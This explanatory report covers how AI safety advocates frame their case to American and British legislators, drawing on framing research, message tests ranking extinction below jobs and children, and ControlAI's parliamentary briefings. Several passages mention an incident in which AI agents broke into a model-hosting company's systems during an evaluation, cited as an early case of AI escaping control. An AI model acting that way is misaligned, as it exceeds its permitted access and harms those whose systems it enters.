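# How AI safety advocates frame their case to legislators and build support across parties

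## What is framing, and how can it affect a vote on an AI bill?

AI safety advocates are people and organisations who want governments to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. In the United States they lobby Congress and the state legislatures, mostly for laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They can offer a legislator different reasons for the same law: advanced AI might kill everyone or permanently escape human control; a hostile state might steal it; chatbots may harm children; automation may put people out of work; a few technology companies may grow too powerful to govern. Framing means presenting an issue through one chosen aspect, and the choice affects what legislators see as the problem and what they think a law should do about it.

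AI does not yet divide the American parties cleanly, so advocates have some choice in how to frame it. At the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a leading voice of the populist right (conservatives who distrust large corporations as well as government), both called for urgent legislation to slow AI, the Hindustan Times reported. The Democratic leaders in Congress also wanted urgent action. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that hasty rules would lose "the race to China", and President Trump called AI's supposed risks to humanity a "hoax".

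### The groups and the legislative setting

ControlAI, which began in London, campaigns on the risk of human extinction and lobbies members of Congress and the British Parliament. Americans for Responsible Innovation is a Washington advocacy group that Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, helped to found. Encode started as a youth organisation and has worked on state bills in California and New York. Humans First organises on the populist right. Public First, which Carson also co-founded, presses for AI regulation through its advocacy arm, Public First Action, with backing from Anthropic, a frontier developer. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose supporters include OpenAI founder Greg Brockman, is on the other side. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The Hindustan Times credits opposition from groups like Leading the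 Future with weakening the California and New York laws below.

The legislative setting, in outline:

- May to July 2025: the House passed a ten-year moratorium on states' enforcing their own AI laws, and the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1.
- September 2025: California enacted a law that requires AI firms to report safety incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million.
- December 2025: New York followed with faster disclosure and larger fines. The same month Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, a step towards preemption, in which federal law or rules override state law.
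- June 2026: Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on incident reports, audits and emergency powers.
- September 2026: Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligent AI outright, while senators from both parties negotiated a milder bill.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats won both houses of Congress. The new members take their seats in January 2027, with Trump still president.

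### Framing, salience and new facts

The communication scholar Robert Entman's widely used definition, reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, describes framing as selecting certain parts of a situation and making them "more salient", or more prominent, in speech or writing. In doing so, a speaker defines a problem, names its cause, makes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. Entman means salience within a text. In the study of legislatures, salience usually has a wider sense, which is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, whichever side they take. For example, a voter can favour AI regulation without considering it when voting.

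Framing changes how information is presented without adding any. *Washington*, a 2007 conference paper on lobbying by Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues, describes an experiment on treatments for lung cancer. Some participants read that 68 of 100 surgery patients were alive after a year, compared with 77 of 100 radiation patients. Others read that 32 died after surgery and 23 after radiation. The odds were the same, but many more people chose radiation when they read about deaths.

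Events work differently from framing. In 1991 the House endorsed a superconducting supercollider, a giant particle accelerator, and a year later the same members voted against it. Worry about the federal deficit had grown in between, so an argument about cost that had been available all along began to win. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of a company that hosts AI models. The break-in was a new fact, while calling it a burglary, a national-security breach or an early case of AI escaping control is framing. Most campaigners present the fact and frame it at the same time, so if a legislator then changes her mind, it is hard to know whether the fact or the framing persuaded her. A message test, meaning a survey or experiment that compares responses to different arguments, has the same problem when one version contains more facts than another.

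### How a framing could reach a vote

Framing can affect a vote in at least five ways. The most obvious is direct persuasion: a lobbyist gives the argument to a staff member, who takes it to the legislator, who then considers something she had ignored. The political scientist William Riker's example, which Berry and colleagues retell, is Senator Warren Magnuson's fight against shipping nerve gas from Okinawa to the United States. After the Pentagon gave up the idea of landing the gas at Seattle, most senators were relieved that their own states had escaped, and Magnuson could not win by arguing that the gas was dangerous. He argued instead that the Nixon administration had ignored a resolution requiring it to consult the Senate. Riker compared votes on related questions and concluded that the new argument won the ban. But Riker was collecting successes, and it is unclear from the vote whether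 anyone's beliefs changed.

Pressure from constituents takes longer. The argument has to reach voters, raise AI on their list of concerns and lead them to write, call or vote accordingly, and the legislator has to notice. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested one step in this process with about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI and 1,477 from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. Public attention to AI predicted later attention in Congress when people discussed AI in general or its economic side, but not when they discussed its ethical and social implications. This suggests that moral alarm among voters may not reach legislators by itself. The evidence is limited because Schiff measured politicians' posts rather than their votes, used data from before ChatGPT, and cautions that his method can only hint at causation.

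Framing can also bring in allies because, as Schiff notes, it may change who has a stake in an issue. Framing AI as a threat to wages gives unions a reason to get involved, and framing it as a danger to children does the same for parents' groups. Each group brings its own members and its own friends in the legislature. But working with allies limits what a group can say. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) describes a dispute over sulphur in petrol in which environmental groups were on the same side as car manufacturers. The environmental groups presumably had to keep quiet about their other quarrels with the manufacturers over clean air.

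Some legislators already agree with advocates and only need a way to explain their vote to their own party. When Senator Patrick Leahy opposed a constitutional amendment against gay marriage, public opinion was against him on marriage itself, so he argued for states' rights, a traditional conservative principle. A conservative who disliked the amendment could then vote against it without appearing to approve of gay marriage. Trump has called people who want an AI slowdown "treasonists", which makes voting for one politically risky for a Republican. Voting to keep American chips out of China is much less risky. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Speaker Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the year-end defence bill, partly because a scandal had just broken over Nvidia, the leading maker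 of AI chips, and its links to China.

Finally, framing can settle who handles the issue and what kind of bill results. An argument about China fits the annual defence bill. An argument about hacking leads towards liability, as in the AI Agent Accountability Act of Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and an argument about jobs leads towards something like Senator Mark Warner's proposed fund for retraining. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both proposals. Committees care a good deal about who handles an issue. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. A change of frame can also stall a bill, as happened when Republicans added a provision to a bankruptcy bill to shield anti-abortion groups from damages claims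 and the bill became a fight about abortion.

Only the last of these routes leaves a clear public record, since anyone can look up which committee received a bill. A legislator's reasons are much harder to observe, and few will volunteer that they feared a primary challenge.

### Arguing from the listener's values

Advocates tend to argue from their own moral convictions, which is a poor way to persuade people who do not share them. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) reviews a more effective technique, which is to use the audience's own values to argue for a position it would normally reject. The paper relies on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. American liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives put more on loyalty, authority and sanctity.

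In one experiment, conservatives became more supportive of environmental laws after reading about how dirty and impure pollution is than after reading about the harm it does. In another, liberals became more supportive of military spending after reading that the armed forces help to overcome inequality and racial discrimination. In a field experiment on abortion, which is closer to lobbying, door-to-door canvassers persuaded residents when they first drew out a value the resident held and then argued in terms of it. The main explanation is that listeners see that the argument matches their convictions. They may also take the argument as a sign that the speaker is one of their own.

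That second mechanism suggests a limit. Feinberg and Willer think the technique would probably fail if the audience despised the speaker, and give the example of Donald Trump praising the military to liberals for its fairness to the poor. By the same reasoning, a safety group that Republicans regard as a Democratic front would gain little from talking about patriotism, and would do better to find a conservative to make the case. Several studies have also found inconsistent effects, and Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) titled their review of the pooled research on political framing *Real, but Limited*. These experiments also tested members of the public, whereas a legislator has staff, a party and rival lobbyists offering counterarguments.

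In research by Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock?*, moral and economic arguments about new technologies persuaded people about equally well, but moral arguments could also make them less willing to compromise. Most bills pass through compromise, so an advocate who convinces a legislator that an AI bill is a matter of right and wrong may later find it harder to get her to accept only half of it.

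### How rarely the terms of a debate change

An advocate can use moral reframing to change what they tell one listener, but changing the terms on which everybody argues is much harder. Between 1999 and 2002, Baumgartner and colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 issues, a random sample of what Washington lobbyists were working on. When they went back during the next Congress, a new frame had emerged on four of the 98 issues, completely on one and partly on three.

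The details of the four cases are even less encouraging than their number. The complete change concerned a tax on telephone bills that the phone companies wanted Congress to abolish. The proposal died after the economy weakened and the $5 billion a year that the tax raised became the main argument, a shift that no lobbyist had planned. People already in power made two of the partial changes. The Bush administration recast a ban on forest roads as a question of local control, and Senate Republicans brought abortion into the bankruptcy bill. The owners of ordinary shops were the only outside interest to establish a new argument, which was that taxing Internet sales was a matter of fairness between businesses.

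Reframing an issue is hard partly because opponents watch for any attempt and answer it, and the median issue had 19 prominent advocates. Groups also hire staff for their expertise in one line of argument, and coalition partners have to agree to any new one. A lobbyist who returns a few months later with a different argument loses the office's trust. Policy still changed on 41 per cent of the issues, mostly for other reasons, such as elections, outside events or growing attention to an existing argument.

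Four in 98 is not a success rate, because the team could not tell how often anyone had tried. They also could not measure slow change, and they mention capital punishment, where wrongful convictions led to a new argument over many years. Berry and colleagues add that the sample cannot show how an issue gets its first frame, since most of the issues were already well under way.

This last gap matters for AI because safety legislation is newer than most of what they studied, so an advocate who starts early may not have an old frame to replace.

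Competition with China, however, was already an established frame. Schiff found it prominent and bipartisan in American talk about AI before 2020, and Johnson answered the demands of September 2026 in much the same terms. A shock can weaken such a frame for a while. After the attacks of September 2001, lobbyists recast almost everything as national security. Makers of road signs, for example, sought federal money by arguing that drivers would need better signs after a terrorist attack. Some proposals got through before debate returned to normal.

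### One rule, five arguments

A bill modeled on California's law might require frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to the government within 15 days or pay a fine. This is a transparency bill, which makes developers publish safety plans or report incidents but does not require permission to build or release a model. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal reporting duty. California's law did not cover the Hugging Face incident, according to the Hindustan Times, because the break-in occurred during an evaluation. The table shows different arguments for the same rule, based on the same facts. The arguments are invented, and the right-hand column is a guess at what each legislator would want in return.

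| Legislator | Argument for the rule | Likely request |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive | Companies alone now decide whether the public hears about an accident that they caused. | Public reports, larger fines, protection for whistleblowers |
| National-security Republican | Washington should learn that an American model has broken into a network before Beijing does. | Confidential reports to security agencies |
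| Populist Republican | A few billionaires are running experiments on your constituents and need not tell anyone. | No preemption of state laws; a right to sue |
| Union-backed Democrat | Employers must record injuries at work, and AI firms should record failures that put workers at risk. | A wider definition that covers workplace incidents |
| Business conservative | One federal form is cheaper than fifty state forms, and one firm's hidden accident damages the whole industry. | Preemption; an exemption for small firms |

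None of the five arguments mentions extinction, which may be the advocate's real reason for lobbying. Some people object on principle to arguing from reasons other than their own. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals whether they would use such messages, and traced the opposition to concerns about integrity. A practical objection is that legislators and their staff talk to one another, so an advocate can safely give different people different true reasons, but not contradictory ones.

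The harder problem is in the right-hand column. The populist Republican wants state laws left alone and the business conservative wants them gone, so no choice of words will satisfy both. This disagreement has already affected the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking the bill to override only state laws weaker than the bill itself, and that Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not signed on to the changes.

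## Which AI risks do members of the public respond to in message tests?

Campaigners have run experiments to find out which arguments about AI move constituents to press their legislators. Most compare two ways of arguing for a law. Extinction-risk framing is based on the danger that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently escape human control, and concrete-harms framing on harms that people already see or can easily picture, such as lost jobs or danger to children. An American test and a British one ranked AI risks by how willing they made people to act. Extinction came last in both, but a different risk came first in each.

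### The Seismic test of October 2025

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports how 1,063 Americans responded to 18 short messages about AI. The team came from the campaign agency Blue State, the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation. They wrote three messages of similar length on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

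The team surveyed people from five panels on 20 and 21 October 2025. It weighted their answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote so that underrepresented groups counted in proportion to their size.

Surveys often ask people to rate each message on a scale, but respondents tend to rate everything highly. The team instead used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which a respondent sees a few messages at a time and picks the most and the least compelling. Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random. Each message therefore appeared about 3,540 times in total. A typical respondent saw each message three or four times, usually alongside different ones.

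If someone sees messages A, B, C and D and picks A as the most compelling and D as the least, then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. These two picks rank five of the six possible pairs, so only the order of B and C is unknown.

Researchers often fit a statistical model to such choices, but a simple count shows how the scoring works. A message's score is the number of times people picked it as most compelling, minus the number of times they picked it as least compelling, divided by the number of times it was shown. In an invented example, a message about jobs is shown 3,540 times and picked as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 600 times. Its score is 1,200 minus 600, divided by 3,540, or about +17 on a scale from −100 to +100. If everyone picked at random, each message would be most compelling in a quarter of its showings and least compelling in another quarter,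 and would score zero.

Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores of the 18 messages average about zero no matter how strongly the messages moved people. A high score therefore means only that a message did well compared with the other 17.

### Results by theme and group

| Theme | Across all respondents | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | First | Strongest among people of 65 and over with adult children |
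| Children | Second | Also strong among older respondents, and stronger among women; second choice of people without children |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Below average | Best among people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Below average | Better among people aged 35 to 44 |
| Extinction | Last | Worst or second worst in most groups; fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 |

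Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that extinction did worst in every demographic group, but their result for the youngest adults contradicts this. The exception may not mean much. If the sample resembled the population, about 130 respondents (one in eight) were under 25, and a theme could move up or down a place in the ranking by chance in a group that small.

A more serious complication with the jobs result is that people in focus groups cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the threat to it with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message can therefore rank first because it describes what worries people most, without making them think of calling a congressman.

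Messages about children seem to have less of this problem. Focus-group participants kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to their use of chatbots. Scores for messages about children also varied least, so the exact wording made little difference. This helps a campaign, because volunteers, journalists and sympathetic politicians will put its message into their own words.

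One of the three mental-health messages read "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", and respondents disliked it so much that it lowered the average for the whole theme. The other two averaged zero. With only three messages for each theme, one badly worded message can lower a theme's rank by a place or two, and better-worded messages about extinction might have scored higher. Trippenbach and colleagues also compared tactics, such as stressing a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story, and found that the theme mattered more than the tactic. They accept that 18 messages are a small sample of what a campaigner might say.

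Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which the team attributes to a security-minded outlook. The result for Trump voters matters most for building support across parties. A theme with a modest average can be the right one for a particular audience, and a campaigner who read only the overall ranking would drop it.

### Why extinction might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. According to terror management theory, people reminded of their own death become defensive, cling to their existing views and dismiss the reminder. People also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of accelerating AI progress feel unrealistic to them. Finally, people remember and engage with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. All three are well-known findings from other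 fields, but the team concedes that it has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

A simpler explanation is that people may accept the argument and still care more about something else. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 59 per cent of the public agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason, mentioned by 36 per cent, was that other priorities, particularly climate change, were more important. Tests that make people choose between messages measure this preference. Someone can agree with the statement and still pick a message about jobs every time, so the 59 per cent agreement and the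 last place in the ranking may both be accurate.

### The British trial of March 2026

In March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest and social movements, reported a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about harms from AI, and the lab then used an index to measure how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored highest at 100, followed by job losses at 58, damage to human relationships at 38 and extinction at 14. These scores are not percentages of participants willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

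Some months earlier, the lab's director, Nadel (2025), proposed such experiments in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Under his plan, each group reads about a different harm and the researchers compare the groups. If the trial followed his plan for eight groups, each had about 430 people. This design comes closer to measuring persuasion than MaxDiff does, because a person who has read only about extinction cannot score it lower for being less pressing than jobs. The low score for extinction is therefore more informative than a second MaxDiff ranking would have been.

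The American and British studies found different top risks partly because they tested different themes. The American test had no theme for the environment, and the British trial had no separate category for children and chatbots. Messages about jobs did best in the United States, where Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and rising living costs helped, but did much worse than messages about the environment in Britain. It is impossible to tell how much of this difference is due to the countries and how much to the methods. The finding that extinction ranks low is more secure, because it appeared in both countries and with both methods.

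A top score on the index may also be of limited use to advocates who want laws on frontier developers. A voter who worries about AI's water and power use is likely to want limits on data centres, and has no obvious reason to ask for incident reports or audits of models. Focusing on the harm that people most want to act on can lead to a bill that has little to do with the advocate's own concern.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

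Critics of extinction-risk framing often say that it distracts people from harms that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three preregistered survey experiments, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2025). About 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

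The headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Respondents were much more worried about immediate harms in any case, which agrees with the rankings above. This removes one objection to campaigners raising both subjects, because a new worry does not seem to displace an existing one.

The experiments do not fully answer the critics' argument. Reading a few headlines takes a minute, but a committee has a fixed number of hearing days and a newspaper a fixed number of pages, so extinction could still crowd out child safety there even if it does not do so in readers' minds. Hoes and Gilardi also measured concern rather than willingness to act, so their result is consistent with the British one, in which people who read about extinction were less willing to act on it than on other harms.

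### Sentences, stories and longer arguments

MaxDiff messages are single sentences, which are too short for some arguments. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories built on statistics, because readers found them more vivid.

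This makes it harder to interpret a ranking of themes. A message about a particular boy's death can include his name, age and family, while a message about extinction has no particular victim to describe. The children's theme may do better partly because it is easier to tell as a story. If so, an extinction campaign with a good story might close some of the gap. In the American test, however, storytelling messages did worse than plain statements of risk, probably because one sentence is too short to make anyone care about the person in it.

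Length can matter even more for messages about extinction, because the argument has several steps. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk followed by a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the probability of existential risk if AI development continued unimpeded rose from 50 per cent before the event to 70 per cent afterwards, and people who knew least about the subject moved furthest. But these people had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk and started with a high estimate, there was no comparison group, and they answered straight after the talk. Still, the survey suggests that a single sentence is a poor test of an argument that an advocate would normally make over half an hour, as in a meeting with a legislator's staff.

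The British survey *UK Compass* (2026) surveyed 2,774 adults and had participants rate five policy messages as they heard them. The strongest message named who was responsible and what should be done. Entman's definition of a frame includes a cause and a remedy, but most of the risk messages in the other tests offered at most one of these. Part of the weakness of extinction messages may be that they leave the audience with nothing to ask for.

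### From a survey answer to a legislator

Participants in the American test had to predict what would make them act, which people are not very good at. The British trial did better by offering a real petition. A quarter of participants signed it, but we can infer little about framing from that without knowing how many would have signed after reading nothing.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 14,779 participants talked to a chatbot. Most discussed one of eight political issues, each with a real British petition, while a control group discussed something unrelated. The political conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that effects on attitudes were correlated with effects on signing. If that also holds for written messages, a group that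 wants signatures could choose the wrong message by testing only for concern or agreement.

A signature takes a few seconds, and many people who sign will never mention AI to a candidate, so signatures are weak evidence of how legislators will vote. Schiff's study of Twitter also suggests that public attention does not always reach Congress. Finding out how legislators respond therefore takes a different kind of study, such as a field experiment on state legislators.

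Survey respondents also hear only one side. In an actual campaign, economists answer warnings about job loss by promising new jobs, and companies answer warnings about children by pointing to new parental controls. Opponents read the same research. In *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an essay on the website of the online-course company DeepLearning.AI, a critic of these campaigns agrees that messages about job loss and harm to children motivate people to act. He therefore tells readers to expect a flood of them, and accuses campaigners of taking a one-sided view of complex issues for their own benefit. Trippenbach and colleagues expect industry to respond similarly, by dismissing concern about AI as a moral panic. None of the tests shows which messages still persuade people who have heard such replies.

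Several of the researchers also have a stake in the results. Seismic and Blue State do campaign work, and the paper argues at length against extinction messages before presenting the survey as validation. This may explain why the abstract overstates the finding. On the other hand, the team says that early warnings of mortal danger moved its own members to act, so the result went against their personal experience. In its proposal on Manifund, a funding website, the Social Change Lab promised findings that AI safety campaigners could use immediately and advice to at least two advocacy groups. The lab also works on climate campaigns, and the Climate Emergency Fund was among its recent funders, a connection some readers will notice because environmental harms came top. Preregistration is a safeguard because it leaves researchers less freedom to pick the analysis they like best, but it does not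 control which harms they include or how well they describe each one.

### Do results from before September 2026 still hold?

All the rankings above predate the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the calls for a slowdown that followed in September. News probably affects such results. The American survey took place about two months after Adam Raine's death became a national story. Trippenbach and colleagues show that Google searches for AI and suicide jumped at that time and that searches for AI regulation rose with them. The extinction statement of 2023 and the British government's AI safety summit later that year had hardly affected searches for regulation. They warn that search data are volatile. The Social Change Lab found that anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers in the week when the scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, making sexualised images of real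 people was at its height.

The Seismic team's own theory implies that extinction messages could become more effective. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, changed opinion even though its subject was the end of civilisation. The team's explanation is that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. On this account, AI extinction lacked a precedent in 2025. The Hugging Face incident, in which nobody died, gives campaigners a small but real one to point to.

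Such an example probably strengthens a message about AI escaping control more than one about everybody dying, though the two are easy to confuse. The American test had no separate theme for AI systems that attack networks or act outside their instructions, so we can't know from its ranking where that argument would have placed, even in 2025.

Since Trump's "hoax" remark, his voters may also have begun to hear some of these messages as criticism of him. Weapons messages seem the least likely to be heard this way, because a Republican can worry about terrorists without disagreeing with the president, but this is a guess.

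Jobs and children probably still rank ahead of extinction, because nothing in the events of 2026 made either less pressing. The size of the gap is much less certain. Repeating the test with the same 18 messages and a few about the break-in would show how much the gap has changed. The original fieldwork took two days.

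## Should advocates talk to legislators about human extinction?

Extinction came last in both message tests, but a private meeting with a legislator leaves time for the whole argument, so advocates disagree about how closely to follow the tests there. Some bring up extinction early because it is their real reason for meeting, while others stick to harms that a legislator can already picture.

### The case for saying it plainly

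ControlAI's argument begins with what a law would contain. Most harms from AI happen when somebody uses a finished product. People who fear extinction worry about an earlier stage, when a company trains a system that nobody may be able to control, so they want rules on development as well as use. Leticia García Martínez, who leads the group's work with British parliamentarians, listed such rules in 2025 on the forum LessWrong, where she posts as leticiagarcia. She wanted an independent regulator, and licences for operating large computing centres and for training any model that takes more than 10^25 arithmetical operations, a threshold meant to cover only the largest models. The regulator could forbid AI that improves itself, and superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every area.

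A legislator who has heard only about chatbots and teenagers has no reason to write any of this. She will probably regulate what companies sell, but if ControlAI is right, a dangerous system could escape before anyone sells it. The Hugging Face break-in gives this some support, since it happened during an evaluation and fell outside California's reporting law. By the same reasoning, ControlAI declines to support moratoriums on AI data centres, according to its account of its American work, because they do not address extinction risk, although environmental harm was the most effective theme in the British trial.

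García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, warns that an advocate who changes the message to please one party gives up the chance to convince that party of the problem, and will lose the listener's trust once the inconsistency comes out.

Few legislators will come across the argument on their own. García Martínez quotes Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a small organisation that openly lobbied Congress for strong safety laws. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices he met with were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Two months later, he met a member of the House who did not know that people cannot simply look inside a large language model and see how it works. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. Green-Lowe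 concluded that most politicians would never understand the danger of superintelligence unless somebody went to Washington and told them.

He was trying to raise money for his organisation, so he had an interest in that conclusion, but his examples are specific and García Martínez found much the same in London. One of his examples also supports a more modest approach, because a legislator can see that whistleblowers lack protection, and fix it, without having any view on extinction.

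### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. A little over a third sat in the House of Commons and about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She first looked for members already interested in AI, but this was slow, so she wrote to others without an introduction and kept writing until they answered. Two people from ControlAI led most of the briefings, which took about 45 minutes.

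García Martínez thinks much depends on how an advocate raises the subject. One who opens by claiming that AI could cause human extinction invites the question "How so?" and lacks the authority to answer it convincingly. She handed parliamentarians the 2023 statement on extinction risk and let them read the names of the signatories, who include Nobel laureates and executives of the companies building AI. Then she explained why such people might worry. One of her main points was that developers grow AI systems rather than build them, because engineers do not write the behaviour line by line, and inspecting the finished system reveals little about how it works. She left out most technical detail because parliamentarians who support a campaign have to explain it to constituents and colleagues in their own words.

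Some listeners were hard to persuade. A staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop it from building anything dangerous. Others suspected technology executives of exaggerating their products' power to attract investment. She replied that scientists gave the same warning, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about the risks.

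She asked the parliamentarians to support a campaign statement publicly, and one in three agreed. Staff and MPs had told her at the start that nobody would put their name to a text containing the word "extinction".

By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone, and more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the statement. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. The number then rose steadily to 40 or 50, after which supporters began to introduce their colleagues and each new one took less work. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports a total of 125 supporters from more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who were not supporters before their meeting signed.

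### How much the signatures prove

The text that the parliamentarians signed is milder than the word "extinction" suggests. They first attribute the concern to Nobel laureates, AI scientists and chief executives, who "have stated" that reducing the risk should be a global priority. They then praise specialised AI for its benefits to medicine and growth, and warn that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. Finally, they ask the British government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

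A parliamentarian could sign the text because she worries about national security or wants the government to keep its word, without thinking extinction likely. García Martínez reasonably treats each signature as an acknowledgement of the concern about extinction. But the text combines at least three arguments, so we can't tell from the number of signatures how much the extinction argument contributed.

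The figures come from ControlAI. lgonza and a co-author, who wrote the later assessment, disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and that they let ControlAI comment on a draft. ControlAI also chose whom to approach, and people who accept a stranger's invitation to a briefing on AI risk are presumably more curious about it than their colleagues.

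There is no comparison group either. Nobody briefed a similar set of parliamentarians about cyber-attacks and then asked for the same signature, so we can't tell whether talk of extinction raised or lowered the rate of signing. The results do refute the prediction that nobody would sign. An organisation that holds this many meetings could easily run a fair test, though García Martínez might well refuse on principle. It could randomly assign half the parliamentarians on its list to meetings that open with extinction and half to meetings that open with cyber-attacks, then ask everyone to sign the same text.

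The rise from a third to nearly a half is hard to interpret for similar reasons. During those months the spread of sexualised fake images became a political scandal, and García Martínez accepts that harms of this kind led some parliamentarians to try to understand AI better. New supporters also risked less by signing once dozens of their colleagues had.

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won over 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, whereas ControlAI won half that number in 16 months with about three people working on Parliament. This suggests that briefing legislators one at a time is an efficient way to collect names. It is weak evidence about framing, because the campaigns differed in their cause, their decade and what they asked for.

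Gathering signatures is also only a step towards passing a law. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with help from ControlAI, tabled an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote. Most of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers and peers, who do not control the government's bills. lgonza found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

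### ControlAI in Congress

ControlAI's method has reached fewer legislators in person in Washington than in Britain. lgonza reports that the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress, and aides at more than 90 offices, in about nine months. ControlAI claims more than 100 briefings of members and staff since mid-2025, and more than 195,000 messages from citizens to elected officials. Unlike the British figures, these do not include how many legislators took a public position afterwards.

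ControlAI gives both parties the same message but chooses messengers to suit the audience. Its advertisement for a *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (2026) sought someone in Washington to work mainly with Republican members and the national-security community. A volunteer's *Meeting Cheat Sheet* for similar meetings advises advocates not to "lead with doom" and to show the list of signatories early. Its suggested requests include a ban on superintelligence under national-security powers. It also wrongly describes the 140 British briefings as congressional, an error that a sceptical aide could easily find.

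Some members of Congress were already willing to discuss the subject. At a House hearing in June 2025, the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until "we know it's safe", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 40 sitting members have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work), up from a handful in early 2023. But Congress has 535 voting members, and discussing a risk does not commit any of them to a ban.

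Legislators' worries are also mixed. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the office of Representative Dave Min, describes a House subcommittee round table in April 2026 where the conversation turned to fears of destruction. But one member was alarmed about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another asked about pornographic images made with a real person's likeness.

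### The case against

Many advocates who fear extinction avoid leading with it. Legislators have bus services and hospital waiting lists to deal with, and extinction seems to them a remote danger they can do little about. A British parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" He added that he could go home very aware of the problem and still not know what to do. García Martínez now brings up practical steps earlier in the meeting.

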